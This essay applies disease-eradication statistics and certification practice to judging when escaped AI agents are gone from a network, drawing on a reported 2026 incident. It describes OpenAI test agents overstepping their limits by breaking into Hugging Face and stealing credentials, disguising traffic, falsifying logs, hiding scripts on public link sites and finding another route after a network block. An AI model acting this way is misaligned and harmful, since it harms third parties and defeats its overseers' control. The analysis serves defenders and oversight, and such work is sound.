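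The United States kept its measles elimination status for 26 years even though cases continued to occur. Associated Press' *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (2026) reports that after eliminating the disease in 2000, the country usually had fewer than 200 cases a year, most of them tied to international travel. If elimination had required the virus to be absent, the country would have failed to qualify nearly every year.

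In November 2025, Canada, which had eliminated measles in 1998, lost its elimination status, and so did the region of the Americas. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) said that imported cases had triggered most of the outbreaks then active in seven countries. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their status on 17 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026), a review commission had found that the same genotype and lineage of the virus had circulated in each country for at least 12 months.

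A country can also regain its measles-elimination status. The Americas first eliminated measles in 2016, later lost the status, and regained it in 2024 after Venezuela and Brazil had stopped the virus from spreading. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports that PAHO's director said in November 2026 that Canada had ended the outbreak that led to the loss of its status. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia, which have just lost theirs, will have to stop transmission for at least a year to regain it.

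Before copying this arrangement, a network's owner should consider how slowly it reacts. The United States was still officially free of measles when most of its 7,000 or more cases in 2025 and 2026 were recorded. The delay does limited harm because doctors treat patients without waiting for a ruling on elimination, and Associated Press calls the loss of status largely symbolic. In a company, however, staff usually rely on the all-clear to decide whether to reconnect machines and relax their monitoring.

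The arrangement also depends on a short return being tolerable. A few measles cases that arrive through an airport harm the people infected, but vaccination usually prevents an epidemic. An agent, however, can do most of its damage within days. OpenAI's agents were extracting data from Hugging Face about three days after they regained internet access. A defender could still define success as ending every return quickly, but "quickly" would have to mean within minutes or hours.

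### Smallpox, rinderpest and stored virus

For two diseases, one of them smallpox, the risk of a return no longer comes from other countries. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and the virus has no animal host, so laboratory samples were the only known source left. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. After WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to the two sites that still hold the virus.

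Similarly, international agencies declared the cattle disease rinderpest eradicated in 2011 and then pressed laboratories to destroy their samples or move them to approved sites. The Pirbright Institute in England destroyed its last samples in 2019.

Searching the population does little to prevent this kind of return. In 2014 staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Examining every person on Earth for a rash would not have found those vials. The probability of introduction stays low because people know where the virus is, limit who can reach it and destroy what nobody needs. As long as these controls work, old evidence of absence keeps almost all its value, and countries have been able to stop routine smallpox vaccination.

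A developer that locks up a model's checkpoints is doing something similar and may also find that its inventory was incomplete, as OpenAI did on 29 July. The analogy is limited, though, even for a model whose weights nobody else has. Locking up smallpox removes its main source, but locking up one model does nothing about another that is equally good at breaking into networks, or that finds what the first left behind.

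### Estimating the probability for an agent

The rule allows the probability of introduction to change from one period to the next. Ausvet's *Confidence of population freedom for multiple time periods*, a public online calculator, takes a separate value for each period. The user only has to know or be able to estimate each value, but that is the hard part when the calculation is about an AI agent.

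Watkins and colleagues had 30 years of records. Suppose a company has only 30 days of records since removing an agent, with monitoring good enough to catch any return, and they show none. By the rule of three, the chance of a return could still be almost 10 percent a day. At that rate, the agent would have about a 95 percent chance of returning in the next 30 days.

A longer record would help if the conditions stayed the same, as they roughly did for polio in Australia. For an agent, at least three conditions change, including the model's skill and the amount of time and computing the agent gets. Skill can rise suddenly, as when two new models took over a test network that an older one from the same company had never taken over. With more time or computing, each extra day or copy of the agent is another chance to find a way in.

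Changes to the network can also make a return more or less likely. Staff may accidentally open a gap, or close one that an agent was about to find. OpenAI's rebuilt package service held for at most about a day of renewed testing. At that rate, another escape could be expected almost daily, but the rate no longer applied once OpenAI removed the service from its research sandboxes.

Suppose the worked run has levelled off at 94.7 percent, and then a stronger model becomes available and the probability of introduction rises from 0.05 to 0.2 per period. The next clean search leaves the probability of absence at 86 percent. Further clean searches leave it at 82 percent, then 79, and it eventually settles at 75. Nothing has gone wrong in the network and the search is as good as ever, but each clean report justifies less confidence than the one before. A team that didn't know about the new model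 would keep reporting 95 percent. (The 0.2 is again only an illustration. Nobody has published a figure for how much a new model changes this probability in a real network.)

Even with plenty of records, defenders may have trouble counting returns. Genetic tests showed polio officials that the virus found in Borno in 2016 had been there all along, missed by earlier searches, while the virus found in Malawi had come from Pakistan. Security teams have no test as dependable. Logs may show when an account first appeared, but agents can falsify logs, and a return that uses an old stolen key can look just like access that never ended. If a team counts agents that were never removed as returns, it will overestimate both the probability of introduction and how well its searches work.

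The rule also treats arrivals as independent of the defenders' work. But an agent with an unfinished task may make more attempts to get in because it was stopped, unlike a virus stopped at a country's border. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents met a network block and then went out by another route. The probability of introduction may therefore be highest just after a removal, when the agent still has the same task and the defenders most want to declare success.

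The rule is still useful because defenders can run it with a range of values for the chance of return and see whether their conclusion still holds at the high ones. If an agent might have a 20 percent chance of getting back in each month and the monthly search has a sensitivity of 0.5, no clean record, however long, will justify 95 percent confidence that the agent is gone. In that case, defenders would do better to improve the search or make a return less likely than to extend the record.

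Stopping the agent from running, if somebody can, is the surest way to make a return less likely. If it is still running and still has a reason to get in, a clean record supports "absent as of this date, still watched" much better than "eradicated". Gormley and colleagues make a similar distinction for pests. They call a single cleared zone "free" and reserve "eradicated" for the whole region or country, where there is no neighboring infested zone.

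Both the date and the continued watching are necessary. If the defenders in the worked run stopped searching and the probability of introduction stayed at 0.05 per period, the probability of absence would fall from 94.7 percent to 90 percent after one period and to 51 percent after twelve, about where it was before the first search.

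## Deciding how long to keep looking

Most of the eradication programmes described so far stopped searching when the probability of absence passed a fixed level, often 95 percent. In *Optimal eradication* (2006), Regan, McCarthy and colleagues argued that such levels are arbitrary. They called it "fanciful" to be sure that an invasive plant is completely gone, and proposed stopping when one more survey would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

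Suppose another week of searching a network would cut the probability that an agent remains from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. That week has a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a false all-clear, so it is worth doing only if a false all-clear would be worse than 40 weeks of searching.

### The cost function

In the notation of later papers, the net expected cost of declaring eradication after d clean surveys in a row is:

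NEC(d) = (d − 1) × Cs + u(d) × Ce

- d is the number of consecutive surveys that found nothing.
- Cs is the cost of one survey.
- u(d) is the probability that the species is still present after those d surveys, or 1 minus the probability of absence.
- Ce is the expected cost of a false all-clear, including the plant's escape and the damage it does.

Search costs rise with each survey while the expected loss falls, and the best time to stop is when their sum is lowest. (The function counts d − 1 surveys, presumably because the manager has already paid for the first clean one when the question of stopping comes up.)

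In *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009) used the estimate u(d) = 0.136^d, which means that each clean survey removes about 86 percent of the remaining doubt. The table combines this estimate with an invented cost for a false all-clear, equal to the cost of 200 surveys. All costs are in multiples of the cost of one survey.

| Clean surveys | Cost of searching | Expected loss | Total |
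|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.01 | 4.01 |

Three surveys are cheapest here, and they remain cheapest for any price between about 63 and 460 surveys. When u(d) has the form r^d, calculus gives the approximate answer directly:

d = ln(k × Ce / Cs) / k, where k = −ln(r)

Because of the logarithm, the number of surveys needed changes slowly. If a false all-clear would do seven times as much harm, only about one more survey is needed. This assumes that each survey has a fresh chance of finding what the others missed.

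### One weed, 3 years or 11

Regan and colleagues' example was bitterweed (*Helenium amarum*), a daisy that poisons livestock. They calculated exactly how long to keep looking for it using stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future to find the best choice at each stage. A simple rule of thumb gave much the same answer. They recommended declaring the weed eradicated after three years of clean surveys. The Australian programme had stopped four years after the weed seemed to disappear, which they judged precautionary.

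Calculating u(d) required the chance that a survey would detect the weed and the chance that an undetected infestation would persist from year to year. Both are hard to estimate. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout, Salomon and McCarthy, 2009) instead uses the dates on which people had seen the plant, with a method that the statistician Andrew Solow published in 1993.

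The method compares the time since the last sighting with the record of earlier sightings. Suppose people saw a weed five times in ten years, then not at all for five. If it were still there and as easy to see as before, the chance that all five sightings would fall in the first ten of the fifteen years is (10/15)^5, or 13 percent. After another five years without a sighting, the chance falls to 3 percent. The analyst combines this evidence with a prior to get the probability that the weed is still present.

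Rout and McCarthy (2008) reported at a conference that the recommendation for bitterweed rose from 3 clean years to 11. They used the same data as Regan and colleagues, but Solow's equation gave a much higher probability that the weed remained. The equation assumes a constant sighting rate, which is doubtful for a plant that people are removing. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy found that allowing the rate to decline generally made the recommended search even longer.

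In the 0.136 example, changing the method for estimating the probability of presence raised the cheapest number of surveys from 3 to 11, with no change in the cost of a false all-clear. For that cost alone to produce the same increase, it would have to be about 8.5 million times as high, so a disagreement about it would hardly ever change the answer as much.

*Killing off alien invaders* (2014), a press release from an Australian research centre, reports that a small infestation of bitterweed was found at the original site many years after the programme ended. The release treats the infestation as a survivor, which is plausible for a plant with long-lived seeds. If the 0.136 estimate had been right for bitterweed, the chance of any remaining after four clean years would have been about 1 in 3,000. A single failure can't show that 11 was the right number, but it suggests that the case for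 stopping at 3 assumed too low a probability that the weed was still there.

### Allowing for wrong estimates

If the estimate of u(d) may be badly wrong, a manager might prefer a decision that works tolerably well for many values of u(d) to one that is best for a single value. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy used *info-gap theory* to look for such a decision. The manager sets the highest total cost they could accept. The analyst then finds the number of surveys that allows for the largest error in the estimate of u(d) while keeping the cost below that limit.

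The next table continues the example, with a false all-clear still costing 200 surveys and a limit of 10 surveys on the total cost.

| Clean surveys | Estimated probability of presence | Highest probability the limit allows | How many times too low the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25% | 4% | 16 |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 2.5% | About 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | 0.5% | About 2.3 million |

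By the measure in the last column, ten surveys are far more robust than three. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy concluded more generally that managers who doubt their estimate should do at least the number of surveys that minimises cost. Later papers also use this approach, including *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* (2023), which applies it to the possible arrival of a gecko on an Australian island.

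The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich criticized the method in a hostile online review, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). He gave a counterexample to the general conclusion and argued that the method measures robustness only outwards from the estimate, so it helps little when the estimate might be far from the truth. Sniedovich (2012) repeated this argument in a journal article for ecologists.

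The table supports Sniedovich's point. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the species survives where the surveys can never detect it. After three surveys, the expected total is 2 + 0.02 × 200 = 6, which is within the limit of 10. After ten surveys, it is 13, which is over the limit. The supposedly more robust plan fails because it spends nearly the whole budget repeating surveys that can't detect the species. Sniedovich pointed out that with no usable estimate at all, the calculation favours a single survey, since that leaves the most money to absorb a loss.

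Rout, Thompson and McCarthy had partly conceded this, writing that uncertainty should not be "so severe that a reasonable nominal estimate cannot be selected". Their advice to search a little longer than the optimum is good when the detection rate is roughly known. But a team whose main worry is a blind spot would do better to spend the money on a different kind of search, or on rebuilding machines and replacing keys.

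Meeting the original cost rule also doesn't show that the network is clear. If repeated scans have stopped reducing the probability that an agent remains, another scan isn't worth its cost, so the rule justifies stopping even if that probability is still 20 percent.

### The price of a false all-clear

Applying the cost rule requires putting a price on the worst outcome. In *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues showed how much the decision to stop looking can depend on that price when detection is slow. They studied foxes on Phillip Island, near Melbourne, where foxes had helped to reduce ten penguin colonies to one. They estimated that 11 foxes remained in June 2012, and asked how long managers should keep looking if they detected no more.

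The programme cost about AU$160,000 a year. If the managers stopped too soon, they might have to repeat six years of work, so the researchers set the cost of a false all-clear at AU$960,000. The cheapest choice was to declare success after three years, when the programme would have spent AU$320,000 under the formula and faced an expected loss of about AU$300,000. But the probability of success was only 69 percent, even counting the island as cleared if one fox remained. Allowing for one survivor may be reasonable with foxes, because one alone may not be able to start a new population, but it would not be reasonable with an AI agent's footholds.

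With a price of AU$16 million, or 100 years of management, the best time to stop moved to as late as nine years. Rout and colleagues called their lower figure a baseline that left out lost tourism and harm to wildlife, and said such losses were extremely difficult to express in terms comparable with management costs. The recommendation therefore ranged from three to nine years, depending on a number they could only partly estimate. If someone believes the worst outcome is catastrophic and can't put a limit on its harm, that harm outweighs everything else in the calculation, which then recommends searching for as long as it reduces the risk at all.

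Rout and colleagues replied that they meant the method to expose "the hidden trade-offs" in any decision to declare eradication, not to dictate a date. Someone who insists on a 95 percent probability of success is also putting a cost on a false all-clear without stating it. On Phillip Island, that probability passed 95 percent after nine years, so a manager who waited for it would be acting roughly as if a false all-clear cost AU$16 million. Choosing a fixed number of days also assumes an unstated cost, as a company would if it took the 60 days in CISA's guidance as the length of its watch.

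The reply is right that a fixed level doesn't avoid the judgement, but that doesn't make the cost of future damage any easier to estimate. A fixed level also has an advantage that Rout and colleagues don't weigh, which is that a manager under pressure to reconnect can lower an estimate of future damage more easily than a published 95 percent target. The calculation is probably most useful when run backwards, so that the team works out what cost of future damage would justify stopping today and its managers say whether they believe that figure.

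Whoever decides how long to search should also ask who would be harmed by a false all-clear. A company bears most of the expense of its own search, but other people may bear much of the harm from a false all-clear. In July 2026, an estimate based only on OpenAI's own losses would have left out the break-in at Hugging Face and understated the harm from an early restart.

### What is known for agent incidents

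The public record contains a good deal about what agents did in 2026 and very little that would fit into the cost function.

| Input | What is public | What appears to be unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another search (Cs) | Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of free credits to read transcripts | What any company spent looking for survivors, or lost while its systems were offline |
| Probability that something remains, u(d) | Dates of several removals and returns | A prior or a search sensitivity for any removal |
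| Effect of one more search on u(d) | Anthropic's much larger second search found the same four serious incidents | How far that result reduced the chance of a missed one |
| Cost of a false all-clear (Ce) | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets | The cost of that damage, or of a worse case |

Even the $400,000 is only loosely relevant, because it paid for an investigation of past behaviour, not a search for remaining footholds. A company can estimate some of the missing inputs itself. It should know what a day offline or another week of specialists would cost. The damage from a false all-clear is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the agent tries to do and how quickly. An agent may need only days to do serious harm, whereas foxes take years to recover their numbers.

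The probability of presence, u(d), is the weakest input, and the bitterweed results suggest that it matters most. Until somebody measures how well searches find surviving agents, a stopping date calculated for a network will mostly reflect a guess about u(d). A team can still try several guesses and see whether the resulting dates differ by a few days or several months.

### Ending the search without ending the watch

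The fox calculation assumed that the managers would stop all work on the day they declared success. Rout and colleagues suggested studying when to switch to monitoring alone. That is closer to what a network's owner would do, since the owner would release the specialists and put the machines back into service but leave the ordinary alerts on.

The Queensland Government still keeps this kind of watch for bitterweed, requiring anyone who sees the plant to report it within 24 hours. This costs the state little because it doesn't have to send out surveyors. If a pest keeps arriving, the owner also has to decide how densely to monitor for it. *To sample or eradicate?*, a study of gypsy moths in the United States, calculates how many traps to set based on the costs of both monitoring and eradication.

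Good routine monitoring justifies ending the intensive search earlier because it reduces the harm from a false all-clear. In the 0.136 example, if monitoring would catch a survivor soon enough to reduce that harm from the equivalent of 200 surveys to 40, the optimal number of clean surveys falls from three to two.

Monitoring can justify a shorter search only for threats it would detect before they did much harm. These may include an agent that is still running and logging in to machines, if someone responds to the alerts quickly. Monitoring can't detect an unused stolen key, so it isn't a reason to stop looking for one sooner.

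The watch also has no natural end date if the agent could return, because confidence that it is gone eventually levels off. Under Regan and colleagues' rule, by contrast, each clean survey brings the programme closer to the day it can stop. The cost of an open-ended watch belongs in the ordinary security budget, alongside patching and backups.

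## Who makes the declaration, in what words, and what reopens it

In a company, the team that removed the intruder or the team's managers usually announce the result of the search, and all of them have reasons to want the job finished. The programmes against smallpox and polio gave the decision to people who had not done the work.

### How WHO certified the end of smallpox

In the early 1970s, years before the last smallpox case, WHO set its rule for declaring a country free of the disease. The country needed at least two years without a case, and surveillance good enough to have found one. Smallpox usually causes a conspicuous rash, and each patient infects the next within two or three weeks. A chain of infection that survived for two years would have had to pass through more than 30 people without anyone reporting a case.

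Health workers searched throughout the two years. They went from house to house with pictures of the disease, looked for pockmarks on young children, tested samples from patients who seemed to have chickenpox, and kept a register of rumours and their outcomes.

An international commission then inspected the country. WHO convened the first of these commissions in 1973, in South America. Most members were experts from other countries who had no part in running the programme. They read the national report and visited places where an outbreak could have gone unnoticed, and they could withhold their certificate until the country had done more.

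The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. A Global Commission reviewed the worldwide evidence and certified on 9 December 1979 that the disease was gone. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, declared eradication on 8 May 1980. So one group removed the disease, another judged the evidence, and the governments that would act on the result announced it.

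In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed new case of smallpox, and it kept investigating rumours after the declaration. None of those rumours turned out to be smallpox.

### What polio's commissions ask for

In each country, a committee of independent experts reviews the evidence on polio and submits it to the commission for its WHO region. The regional commissions certify only whole regions, because the virus crosses borders so easily. A global commission, set up in 1995, has to decide whether the virus is gone worldwide.

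A region can be certified free of polio only after at least three years in which nobody has found wild poliovirus in patients, healthy people or sewage. Its surveillance must also meet set standards. Each year, health workers must find at least one case of sudden paralysis not caused by polio for every 100,000 children under 15. They must also collect adequate stool samples from at least 80 percent of paralysed children and have an accredited laboratory test them.

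The paralysis target is clever because it shows how well a district is searching for polio, even where there is none. Other illnesses paralyse at least about one child in 100,000 every year, so a district that reports no paralysis is probably not looking for it. CISA's playbooks don't require a comparable check on the search.

Nigeria shows what the stricter process was worth. When the virus reappeared there in August 2016, WHO had to reverse its decision to take the country off the endemic list, but nobody had to withdraw a certificate. The African commission had issued none, and under its three-year rule could not have done so before mid-2017. (The longer wait probably deserves more of the credit here than the commission's independence.)

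There are two good reasons to separate the certifier from the eradication programme. The people who spent years on the programme, and the governments and donors who paid for it, want it to have worked. Other countries may also stop vaccinating because of the declaration, so it has to persuade outsiders.

Independence doesn't give a commission better information. Its members mostly review data the programme collected, so if health workers can't reach a district, the commission has no data from it either. Good members will notice the gap and ask about it.

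In incident response, the nearest equivalent is CISA's power to keep a federal agency's case open. A private company normally decides for itself.

### Hugging Face's declaration of 16 July

Three days after locking the agents out, Hugging Face announced that it had "eradicated the attacker's foothold across the affected clusters". It had closed the flaws the intruder used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had checked its published software and found it clean.

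Hugging Face also said in the announcement that it did not know which model was behind the attack and was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had begun but not finished replacing a wider set of its secrets as a precaution.

Eleven days later Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers the roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July that Hugging Face could recover, mainly from logs on an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The table also draws on *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze.

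| Question | Hugging Face's answer on 16 July | Its answer on 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was it? | Unknown | OpenAI's, during a test |
| Did it reach customers' data? | Still under assessment | Five datasets, plus records of search queries |
| Did it alter public models or datasets? | No evidence of tampering | None affected beyond those five |
| Is the published software clean? | Yes | Yes, files match their expected fingerprints |
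| Had the agent copied data in bulk? | Not addressed | Ruled out for one internal database, from network records |

noze lists independent forensic confirmation among the things still missing on 27 July, since the account came from the victim.

In the July account, the agents had disguised their traffic. According to noze, a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff found once they had worked out the disguise. A team that replaced only the secrets from the first scan would have left the other three quarters working. This is a strong reason to replace secrets more widely than the evidence seems to require, as Hugging Face had begun to do.

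Hugging Face's use of "eradicated" was reasonable in the incident responder's sense, and it limited the claim to the affected clusters. No public evidence has since shown that agents retained working access there. But Hugging Face could not have supported the everyday meaning of the word. It did not know whose agents these were, and they were still running at OpenAI.

Some of the other statements need equally careful reading. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an intruder could have had the access to change a package even if no unauthorized package shipped. The agents did have that access. OpenAI reports that on 13 July they altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to it, though the change never went into use. Likewise, data could have left the company even if there was no bulk copying from one database, and by OpenAI's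 account agents downloaded four private code repositories.

*further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the later discovery of output from the agents' scripts in a public dataset under one of Hugging Face's own accounts. Its writers believe that the agents put the output there using a stolen staff credential. This may contradict the statement that no other "customer-facing" datasets were affected, depending on whether a dataset belonging to the company counts as customer-facing.

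### OpenAI's wording and its conditions for restarting

OpenAI was more guarded in its August report, writing that responders removed "known footholds" and reinstalled "known compromised" machines. In one attack, the agents replaced a trusted software image with their own, and OpenAI found "no evidence" that any other workload had run the replacement.

Because of the word "known", these sentences would be true whether responders had found every foothold or only half of them. To tell which, a reader has to look elsewhere in the report, where the best evidence is the full rebuild that OpenAI began.

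OpenAI made a stronger claim about its customers, writing that the activity had "no impact" on their data. That claim needs more support than "no evidence", which only describes what investigators found. OpenAI may well have had that support, since the agents were in a research environment, but the report does not include it.

OpenAI also changed how it restarts work. On 7 July it had approved a restart and launched several large experiments at once. After 20 July it decided on each workload separately and required monitoring, review, and restrictions on the environment, network and prompts. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk hacking tests needed new approval.

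This is a clear improvement, because a mistaken approval now exposes the company to one workload instead of tens of thousands of agents. The conditions OpenAI lists concern whether it could contain and detect the next attempt. None of them requires a finding that the earlier agents are gone or that a search for leftovers met some standard. Relying on containment and detection is sensible when a return is possible, but it would not help much against a stolen key that still worked somewhere outside the restricted environment.

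OpenAI has not published the criteria a workload must meet to pass, or said who decides. In its plan, it promises to settle who can approve restoration after an incident. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the repairs, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices. Both groups are further from the work than the responders, but nobody outside OpenAI has to agree before a model runs again.

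### What outsiders were allowed to check

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers to "validate key findings". The report does not say which findings, or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any. It lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, which is ordinary after a breach but very different from having an inspector who reports to the public.

The review by METR and Redwood Research was more independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and published their own report. They had planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back in August after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted gaps in it. Through these return visits they obtained records of most of the relevant activity.

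But they were not there to judge whether the agents were gone. Wijk and colleagues say they did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, which are most of the things a certifier would ask about. They also had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not vouch for what it says about the removals.

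The terms are open to other criticisms. OpenAI set the dates and could remove anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to go easy on OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing.

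The reviewers' reasons for accepting the terms are fairly persuasive. No law gave them access, so the alternative was probably no outside review. METR depends on good working relations with the companies it studies and doesn't want to punish those that volunteer information. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, while its own investigation was still under way. The reviewers also negotiated a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they stand by those conclusions.

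The bargain seems to have been worth it for learning how the agents behaved, because the report contains a lot that OpenAI would not have liked reading. But the review is almost no evidence that the removal worked, and its writers never suggested it was. A reader who hears that "independent experts investigated" could wrongly assume that they had checked the all-clear.

### What uninvited outsiders found

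Other people investigated without asking anyone's permission. They had no internal records, but nobody could limit their questions.

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that researchers thought this went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that its report had covered the 13 May event. Neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack, and the researchers found none that it led to a breach.

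In a more troubling example from the same story, outsiders had linked OpenAI's agents to malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their own AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, had found it. If that is right, OpenAI's search of its records had missed an entire incident, and no one at the company could say how many more there were.

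Then on 25 September researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The agents had stored pieces of their scripts in almost a million links on a public link-shortening site. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 scripts, some containing Hugging Face credentials. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such sites but did not know about these links.

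Hugging Face told the researchers that the scripts duplicated ones it already had, and that it had revoked the credentials in July. The discovery therefore does not disprove the declaration of 16 July, because the keys no longer opened anything. It does show that a careful victim, even with help from outside specialists, can miss a very large leftover on someone else's website. It also shows that replacing every credential protected Hugging Face from a leftover it had not found.

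### Matching the words to the evidence

The public statements of 2026 use a small set of phrases, and a reader can easily take one for another.

| Phrase | What it claims | What should come with it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of further access" | Investigators found nothing | What they searched, and how likely they were to find an intruder | The agent is still inside |
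| "Contained" | The agent can't do more for now | What is holding it, and whether anyone has tested that | It still has passwords, or has left notes elsewhere |
| "Removed as of 16 July" | No foothold in the named systems on that date | How the team removed it, and the result of the follow-up search | It got back in on 17 July |
| "Eradicated" | To a responder, every foothold is gone and the weaknesses it used are closed | The same, plus tests of the repairs | It returns through a weakness nobody has found |

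"No evidence" is the easiest phrase to defend and the least informative, because a company that has not looked can say it truthfully. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed that a model had broken in, so before Anthropic contacted them, each could have announced that it had no evidence of an intrusion. The phrase becomes useful when the company also describes its search, as Hugging Face did when it said which files it had compared with their expected fingerprints.

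The word "contained" fits the first hour or so of a response. AISI could have used it on 28 July, when it had stopped every run and isolated the machines, even though its agents' material was still on GitHub.

A search can usually support no stronger statement of removal than a dated one. On 16 July, Hugging Face might have written: "As of today we know of no working access by the intruder to the affected clusters. We have rebuilt the compromised machines and are still replacing other secrets. We do not know who is running the agent, or whether it has stopped." This is less satisfying than "eradicated", but it would not have needed correction when OpenAI came forward.

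Even this version omits how likely the search was to find the agent if any of it remained. Without that number, readers can't tell how strong the dated statement is.

### What has reopened a case

The public record already contains several discoveries that forced somebody to look again at a matter they had thought settled or smaller.

| What turned up | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials in an outside account the agents had used | 20 July | OpenAI learned that its internal incident was probably also an attack on another company |
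| A checkpoint missing from OpenAI's inventory | 29 July | The model family had not been fully shut down |
| Test runs that Anthropic's July review had left out | August | Anthropic's count of serious incidents rose from three to four |
| Signs of probing in May | September | OpenAI notified Hugging Face of further activity |
| Public links holding the agents' scripts | September | Hugging Face learned of leftovers it had missed |

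Luck played a large part in these discoveries. Anthropic's staff came across the missing runs while collecting transcripts for METR. The founders of a start-up called Parse were among the people who found the links. They had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June and wanted to know how.

The discoveries also differ in how much of the declaration they undermine. A stolen credential that still works disproves any claim that no foothold remains, so the team has to go back to removal. A stolen credential revoked months ago doesn't disprove that claim, but it is evidence that the search was less sensitive than the team believed, so the team should lower its estimate of the probability that the agent is gone. A forgotten checkpoint is weak evidence about footholds in the network, but it casts serious doubt on any claim to have stopped every copy.

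Health officials decide in advance what would reopen a declaration. A country loses its measles elimination status after 12 months of continuous spread, and when WHO offered its smallpox reward in 1978, it said what would count as a new case. OpenAI is drawing up triggers that will require staff to escalate when a model tries to cross a boundary, coordinates with other agents without permission or gets around another company's security. Its examples are all things an agent does, and don't include the discovery of an old key or an overlooked copy. Finds of that kind reopened most of the cases above.
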